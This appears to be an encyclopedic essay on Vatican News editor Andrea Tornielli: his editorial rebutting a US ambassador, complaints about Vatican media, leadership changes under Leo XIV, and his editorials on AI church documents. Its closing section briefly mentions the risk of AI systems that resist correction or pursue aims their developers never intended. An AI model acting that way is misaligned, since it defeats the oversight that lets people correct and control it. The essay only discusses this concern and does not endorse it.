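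In *The Pope always speaks as a Shepherd*, Tornielli (2026) answered without naming Burch. He started from the Lateran Pacts, the 1929 agreements with Italy that made the pope sovereign of less than half a square kilometre of Rome. He argued that the pacts were meant to keep the pope independent of every state and did not give him a second, political mission. He quoted Paul VI, who told the United Nations in 1965 that he had only "a tiny and practically symbolic temporal sovereignty" and no ambition to compete with its members.

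Paul VI had gone further three years earlier, when he was still Cardinal Montini, saying that the papacy's moral influence grew after it lost the Papal States, the territory popes had ruled in central Italy until 1870. Tornielli concluded that any emphasis on the pope's role as head of state is misleading, because it "comes at the expense of his one true mission". When the pope speaks about war, migrants, the poor or religious freedom, "he is simply proclaiming the Gospel."

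Burch's spokeswoman declined to comment. Roberto Regoli, a priest and historian of the papacy, largely agreed with Tornielli in National Catholic Register's *Vatican Clarifies Pope's Role 'as Universal Shepherd'* (2026). He said being head of a state is "just functional" to the pope's service as a Church leader. Holquin was delighted and called the editorial an almost unprecedented rebuke to the ambassador of a friendly power.

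The best objection came from a second National Catholic Register article, *Are the US Ambassador and Vatican News Both Wrong* (2026), which also faulted Burch but criticized Tornielli for leaving out papal diplomacy. The Holy See has relations with 184 states, and its standing in international law does not depend on Vatican City. After 1870 it had no territory, yet its diplomatic relations multiplied. The article argued that the pope's speeches to diplomats and parliaments would make no sense if he spoke only as a pastor.

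This is a fair criticism of a text that hardly mentions diplomacy, but it does little to defend Burch's position. Leo had told the Spanish parliament on 8 June that he came "as the bishop of Rome and shepherd of the Catholic Church", and that this mission places the Holy See in dialogue with states. In his account, the diplomacy follows from the religious office, so a pope can address governments while still speaking as a pastor.

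Tornielli did not address Burch's second argument. Even if the pope always speaks as a shepherd, a Catholic official could still ask how far his judgement about a particular war binds people who have seen the intelligence. Tornielli mentioned only that Leo's appeals for peace go "beyond the concept of a 'just war'". Leo had argued this in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he called just war theory outdated, largely because of the destructive power of modern weapons.

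The second Register article also reported a rumour, without naming a source, that Leo or other superiors had asked for the editorial and that the pope wanted to read and approve it before publication. If the rumour is true, the piece was close to a papal statement published under Tornielli's name. Otherwise, Tornielli was a senior employee defending his employer in terms that Leo had used in Madrid. Readers could not tell which, and this may be part of the attraction for the Vatican. The article pointed out that in the past officials would have ignored such an interview, protested internally or summoned the ambassador. An editorial let the Holy See answer Burch in public without a formal quarrel with Washington.

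### Complaints about the Vatican's media

Conservative outlets have criticised the cost and results of the department that Tornielli helps to run. The Daily Compass' *Vatican Communications* (2026) claimed, citing a 2024 budget, that communication took 45.5% of the Holy See's spending, and that almost everyone found the results unsatisfactory. That share looks surprisingly high. In the Associated Press report *Pope introduces new communications chief who shows a more informal approach*, Winfield (2026) says only that the department is one of the largest and costliest in the Holy See, but adds that the Vatican's own financial officials have long complained about its budget and staffing.

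Luigi Bisignani, a columnist for the Rome daily Il Tempo, was harsher. In *Il ruggito di Papa Leone* (2026), he wrote a mock funeral for the era of "Ruffini, Tornielli, Bruni". His main evidence was a huge illuminated display at a meeting of the Italian bishops, with figures for newspapers, publishers and readers scrolling across it. The image is amusing but shows very little about how well Tornielli runs Vatican News.

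Collins's complaints deserve more attention because he knew the newsroom. He says managers often treated employees badly during the merger, and journalists on the non-Italian desks ended up translating official Italian press releases. He also thinks the merger compromised the separate outlets' independence, so that everything now seems to come from the press office. But he left in 2017, before Tornielli arrived, and his account of more recent "toxic" conditions is second-hand.

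Collins aims most of his criticism at the two prefects. Ruffini's department kept using images of works by Marko Rupnik, a priest and artist, after several people had accused Rupnik of abuse. Ruffini defended the policy in 2024, although Francis had already ordered the case reopened. The policy affected outlets whose editorial line Tornielli coordinated, but Ruffini took most of the blame.

Winfield writes that reporters outside the Vatican find the department too slow to answer questions, when it answers at all. She attributes this to a culture of secrecy across the whole Holy See, where nobody recognises a public right to know. Answering reporters is mainly the press office's job, so Tornielli is not the obvious person to blame for this either.

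Tornielli had defended the merger years before most of these articles appeared. He told Arocho Esteves (2019), in *'E pluribus unum'*, that bringing the outlets together "doesn't mean we are all the same", and that the aim was to use people and ideas better and avoid duplication. He said Vatican Radio's survival showed that managers were discussing the reform with the people who did the work. He also saw a future for radio in podcasts and in places such as the Amazon, where many people have no smartphone.

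He also said the Vatican's media should present the pope's whole message, not just the part that suits a political party or movement. For example, he warned against reducing the coming meeting of bishops on the Amazon to one or two issues that liberals or conservatives cared about.

Tornielli was right that the radio would survive, and podcasts have lasted. But his 2023 description of the newsroom, which put translating the pope's messages at the centre of the work, gives Collins some support. A reporter hired to find stories may well experience that as a demotion. The financial case for the merger also remains weak. Collins (2026) writes in *'Tempest in a teacup' shows Leo's confidence in his new comms chief* that the promised savings have been hard to achieve, after eleven years of reorganisation.

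### Under Leo XIV

Francis died in April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV the following month. Tornielli stayed in his post. On 2 June 2026 Leo announced that María Montserrat (Montse) Alvarado would succeed Ruffini, who was approaching retirement. She took over on 1 November, becoming the first woman and the first non-Italian to hold the office.

Alvarado was born in Mexico City and became a US citizen in 2008. She worked for the Becket Fund, an American legal organisation that defends religious freedom, before joining EWTN, a large US-based Catholic broadcaster. From 2023 she was president of its news division, which includes the National Catholic Register and generally leans conservative. She was already due to become Tornielli's superior when the Register criticised his editorial in July.

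The Daily Compass called Alvarado's appointment a clear break with the past, saying Francis had accused EWTN of working against him. Alvarado has been more cautious, telling EWTN before she took office, "In no way am I imposing a vision," and saying she would carry out Leo's.

Alvarado's first weeks suggest she will be a more visible prefect than Ruffini. At a briefing before Leo's trip to South America, she sat beside Bruni, passed on a message from the pope and described his feelings about returning to Peru, where he had worked for years. During the trip, an Italian reporter complained that Leo had not come to talk to journalists on the flight from Buenos Aires to Lima, and quoted Alvarado as saying, "I decided." Collins took the episode as a sign of Leo's confidence in her. If she keeps speaking for the pope so openly, reporters may have less need to search Tornielli's editorials for hints.

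Tornielli's future is uncertain. On 3 June the Daily Compass called him "highly influential" and wondered whether he would last much beyond November. Four days later Bisignani wrote, without giving a source, that he and Bruni were on their way out. The July editorial, published under his usual title, showed he still had the authority to speak on a sensitive matter. But in November McLellan (2026), in *The Vatican communications revolution gets underway*, reported that people saw Alvarado's appointment as a way to bring in American management and diversify a historically Italian leadership. That is not an encouraging sign for an Italian who has held his post for eight years. As of early December 2026, there had been no public report that Tornielli had left, or that Leo or Alvarado had confirmed him.

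## Editorials on artificial intelligence

Tornielli has written at least two editorials on artificial intelligence, one under Francis and one under Leo XIV. Each presents a new Church document and, like his other editorials, lacks such a document's authority. He mostly summarises, so his own views show in what he selects and how he rewords it.

### The two documents

*Antiqua et Nova* ("ancient and new") is a note from two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, and the departments issued it on 28 January. It has 117 numbered paragraphs. The early ones compare human intelligence with AI, and most of the rest give moral guidance on subjects such as work, schools, hospitals and war.

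*Magnifica humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") is Leo's first encyclical, a form that carries more authority than a departmental note. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum novarum*, his encyclical on the upheavals of industrialisation. The Vatican published the new text on 25 May. In an address that day, Leo said the world faced a transformation similar in magnitude to industrialisation, perhaps with even greater consequences (Holy See Press Office, 2026).

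No pope had presented his own encyclical before, as the National Catholic Reporter (2026) noted. The other speakers included Christopher Olah, an atheist and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. He sat in a row of cardinals and theologians.

### "A tool that cannot replace the richness of humanity"

Tornielli (2025) began *AI*, which L'Osservatore Romano printed on 7 February, by calling the name "artificial intelligence" misleading and saying it had done a lot to shape how people see the technology. The remark about public perception is his own, but the criticism of the name comes from the note, which quotes a milder statement by Francis that the word "intelligence" *can* prove misleading.

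The departments traced the term "artificial intelligence" to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who organised a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. He defined its goal only in terms of behaviour, as making machines act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The departments objected that people then assume "intelligence" means the same thing in humans and machines, and preferred to call AI a product of human intelligence.

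Tornielli then wrote that AI is a tool that performs tasks but does not and cannot think. He said it has no semantic understanding (a grasp of what words and things mean) and no genuine creativity. The note also denies that AI can think, but in condensing its 117 paragraphs Tornielli dropped several qualifications, and these omissions all make AI look more limited. A footnote allows people to speak of machines "thinking" if they mean calculation. The departments wrote that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, while Tornielli wrote that it is unable to. They also acknowledged that AI can suggest solutions its programmers had not anticipated.

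Tornielli followed the note closely on responsibility. He wrote that a machine has no moral responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. He also held that people who base decisions on AI should answer for those decisions, and that accountability should be possible at every stage.

Tornielli didn't explain why responsibility is hard to assign. The departments explained that very deep neural networks, the layered systems behind much of modern AI, can solve problems in ways that people struggle to understand. The harm may also appear only years later. If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can blame one another, and a rule that some human must be responsible doesn't help a court choose between them.

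Tornielli also wrote that both the ends and the means of an AI application must respect human dignity and the common good. In the departments' note, this test has a third part, "the overall vision" that an application incorporates, meaning the idea of human beings that developers, owners and regulators build into their products. Tornielli omitted this third part, though it matters a great deal in his second editorial.

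His last main claim was that nobody should entrust a machine with the choice to take human lives. In the note, the departments repeated Francis's call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. They warned that such weapons make war easier to wage and could set off an arms race.

Tornielli added that AI-driven weapons had already caused devastation "in so many current conflicts", without naming a conflict or a weapon. This makes his rule less clear. An army that uses AI to find targets can cause great destruction even if an officer makes the final decision on each strike, and Tornielli didn't say whether he would accept that.

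Tornielli went further than the note in one place. The departments condemned the use of AI for surveillance that exploits people, restricts their freedom or benefits a few at the expense of many, and he applied the same criticisms to AI in general. He did not mention the note's warning about a handful of powerful companies controlling the main AI applications.

### "Remaining human in the age of algorithms"

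The second editorial centres on those companies. Tornielli opened *Remaining human in the age of algorithms* with the threat to human dignity from concentrations of technological power "beyond all control". Abouna, a Catholic news site, reposted the text on 26 May 2026, the day after the encyclical came out.

Tornielli called *Magnifica humanitas* a "summa", or comprehensive summary, that applies the Social Doctrine of the Church to the time of AI, rather than primarily an analysis of AI. He also said it ended the misunderstanding of people who trust in free markets and new technologies and dismiss papal teaching on ecology, unjust economic structures and war. Much of the editorial quotes or paraphrases Leo, but this framing is Tornielli's. He had already argued with people who held these views in *This Economy Kills*. His claim that the misunderstanding had ended was too optimistic, since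 seven weeks later he was answering the American ambassador about Leo's opposition to a war.

Leo's main complaint, in the passages Tornielli chose, is that large companies rather than states control platforms, infrastructure, data and computing power. These companies decide who gets access, what people see and whether they can take part. When a few hold such power, Leo wrote, it tends to become opaque and escape public oversight. Taken literally, this overstates the problem, because Leo also asks governments to regulate the companies, which assumes they still can.

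Olah (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, gave the complaint some support from inside the industry. He said that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for critics who don't share those incentives to tell the labs when they are failing. Asking for criticism is easier than accepting a regulator, but his admission matches Leo's argument for why companies need oversight.

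The editorial's most radical claim is about property. Catholic teaching defends private property but holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, so owners have duties to people who own nothing. Leo extends this to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data. Tornielli quoted the passage without explaining what it would require, which could range from cheaper licences for poor countries to public ownership of data centres.

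A company could object that nobody will spend billions on a system that others are entitled to share. One possible reply draws on Olah's remark that AI models are "made from us, from our words". If so, the public has contributed to them and has some claim on the proceeds. Olah also said that the world has no mechanism for sharing the gains of AI beyond the few wealthy countries that develop it, and called this an unsolved problem. Leo's principle, as Tornielli reports it, does not provide such a mechanism either.

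Tornielli then reported Leo's view that people must ask how an AI system is designed, and what idea of the person and society its data and models contain, before asking whether somebody uses it for a good or bad purpose. A program for ranking job applicants, for instance, could treat a career break as a defect before any employer uses it.

This is sound advice, though harder to follow than Tornielli suggests. Olah said that engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part, whereas AI developers "grow" their models on a huge amount of human thought and speech. Developers can choose the data and the character they want a model to have, and Olah said that choosing the character is partly a question for religion and philosophy. But inspecting the design will not reveal everything the model has learned, so somebody also has to study the finished system.

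Tornielli's practical demands in the editorial are adequate laws, independent oversight, education for users and "a political system that does not abdicate its task". He didn't specify which laws are needed or who should provide the oversight. On jobs, he wrote that governments can no longer rely solely on the "invisible hand" of the market and must promote dignified work and a fair distribution of the benefits. He warned that without political direction, the owners of data and computing power will set the rules and present them as inevitable.

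Tornielli explained Leo's call to "disarm" AI as a call to discredit "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern." The aim is to keep technology from dominating humanity and to open it to discussion, without giving it up. He dealt with war separately, reporting that Leo wants the strictest ethical constraints on military AI because no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. Those constraints would cover far more than the machines that choose their own targets, which had been Tornielli's concern in 2025.

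### Two meanings of "tool"

In the first editorial, Tornielli wrote that AI is a tool. In the second, he reported Leo's view that technology "is not a simple tool". Leo wrote that when technology becomes the standard for judging everything, it begins to dictate what matters and what people can discard.

The two statements are compatible because they concern different mistakes. In 2025 Tornielli warned against treating a machine as a person. Leo argues that a technology, even if it is only a machine, carries the values of its makers and changes the society that uses it. For example, a school that uses software to rank its pupils may start to care mainly about what the software can measure.

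*Antiqua et nova* already described AI as "a tool, not a person" and also stated that technology is not neutral and can shape the world. Tornielli's 2025 editorial included the first idea but left out the second, along with the third part of the moral test. A reader who knew only that editorial could think that the Vatican had later changed its position, when Tornielli had reported more of it the second time.

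He also improved his argument for human dignity. In 2025 he relied heavily on a list of things that AI lacks. In 2026 he quoted Leo's statement that a human face remains at the centre of history "even when machines excel in efficiency". The departments had likewise written that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, citing an unborn child and an unconscious person as examples. If that is right, the Church's case for human dignity does not depend on what AI cannot do.

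### Whether AI can think

The second editorial does not repeat the claim that AI cannot think. That was wise, because part of the claim has aged badly.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). AI can now do creative work, if "creative" means producing something new and important that experts had long failed to find.

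Tornielli could reply that he had confined AI to "the logical-mathematical sphere", where a mathematical proof belongs. He could add that a human mathematician guided the approach, although Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But while a machine can check a proof just by following rules, finding one usually takes ideas, and people readily call that creative when a mathematician does it. By McCarthy's old standard, the name "artificial intelligence" now looks less misleading than Tornielli thought.

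A better defence is that he denied only that AI is "genuinely" intuitive and creative. The departments argued similarly in a footnote that even a future AI that appeared truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature". On this view, no result could show that a machine thinks, so the claim cannot be refuted, but it also does not predict what AI will be able to do. A worker who read in 2025 that AI could not think or create might reasonably, but wrongly, have felt reassured about her job.

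The proof doesn't settle whether AI understands anything. Olah's remarks are more relevant to that question because he leads a team that studies what happens inside the models. He said that the team finds evidence of introspection, structures that mirror results from neuroscience, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. By "functionally" he meant that the states resemble emotions in what they do, which leaves open whether the model feels anything. He said he did not know what the findings meant and asked for continued discernment.

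Olah helped found a company that sells these models, and the company may benefit if people find them mysterious. Still, his uncertainty seems more reasonable than Tornielli's flat denial. According to Olah, Leo also observes that the models remain mysterious in important ways, even to the people who train them.

The best argument on Tornielli's side is based on the human body. The departments wrote that human intelligence grows through sensation, emotion, relationships and a personal history, while AI learns from data. A commentary on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and society, discusses Leo's similar account of the person alongside Olah's findings. It describes human beings as embodied, relational creatures with a conscience, who cannot have those traits without also being vulnerable and mortal. This is a good reason to think AI differs from people. But to show that AI understands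 nothing, the Church would also have to show that understanding requires a body, and the note mostly assumes this.

Experiments are even less able to settle questions of moral responsibility. At the presentation, Czerny (2026), a cardinal in the Curia, described conscience as the innermost part of a person, where one hears God's voice and becomes able to respond. He said the Church's view comes from revelation. Neither a mathematical proof nor a brain-like structure in a neural network can count for or against it.

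Tornielli's conclusion that people should answer for what their machines do can hold even if his theological view of thought is wrong. Employers are often liable for their employees' mistakes, even though employees can think.

### The risk of losing control

Neither editorial discusses the danger that people might lose control of AI systems. When Tornielli wrote in 2026 of power "beyond all control", he meant the power of companies. His warning about technology dominating humanity is closer to this danger, but he was explaining who has the right to govern and did not consider a system that resists correction or pursues aims its developers never intended.

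Tornielli left out the longer-term danger of humans losing control of AI, although *Antiqua et nova* discusses it. The document says that as AI models become more capable of learning independently, the human ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". It also says that some AI researchers see an "existential risk", a threat to the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and that this danger demands serious attention. It treats misuse by malicious people as more pressing, which may be why Tornielli omitted the longer-term danger. In 2025, however, he did write about disinformation, jobs, social control and autonomous weapons.

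Calling AI a tool may also have made the problem harder to see, since people don't usually worry that a tool will act against them. The departments used the word too, but they recognised that some AI systems follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct. The independent oversight Tornielli called for in 2026 could help, provided that the overseers test what the systems do as well as monitor how the companies behave.
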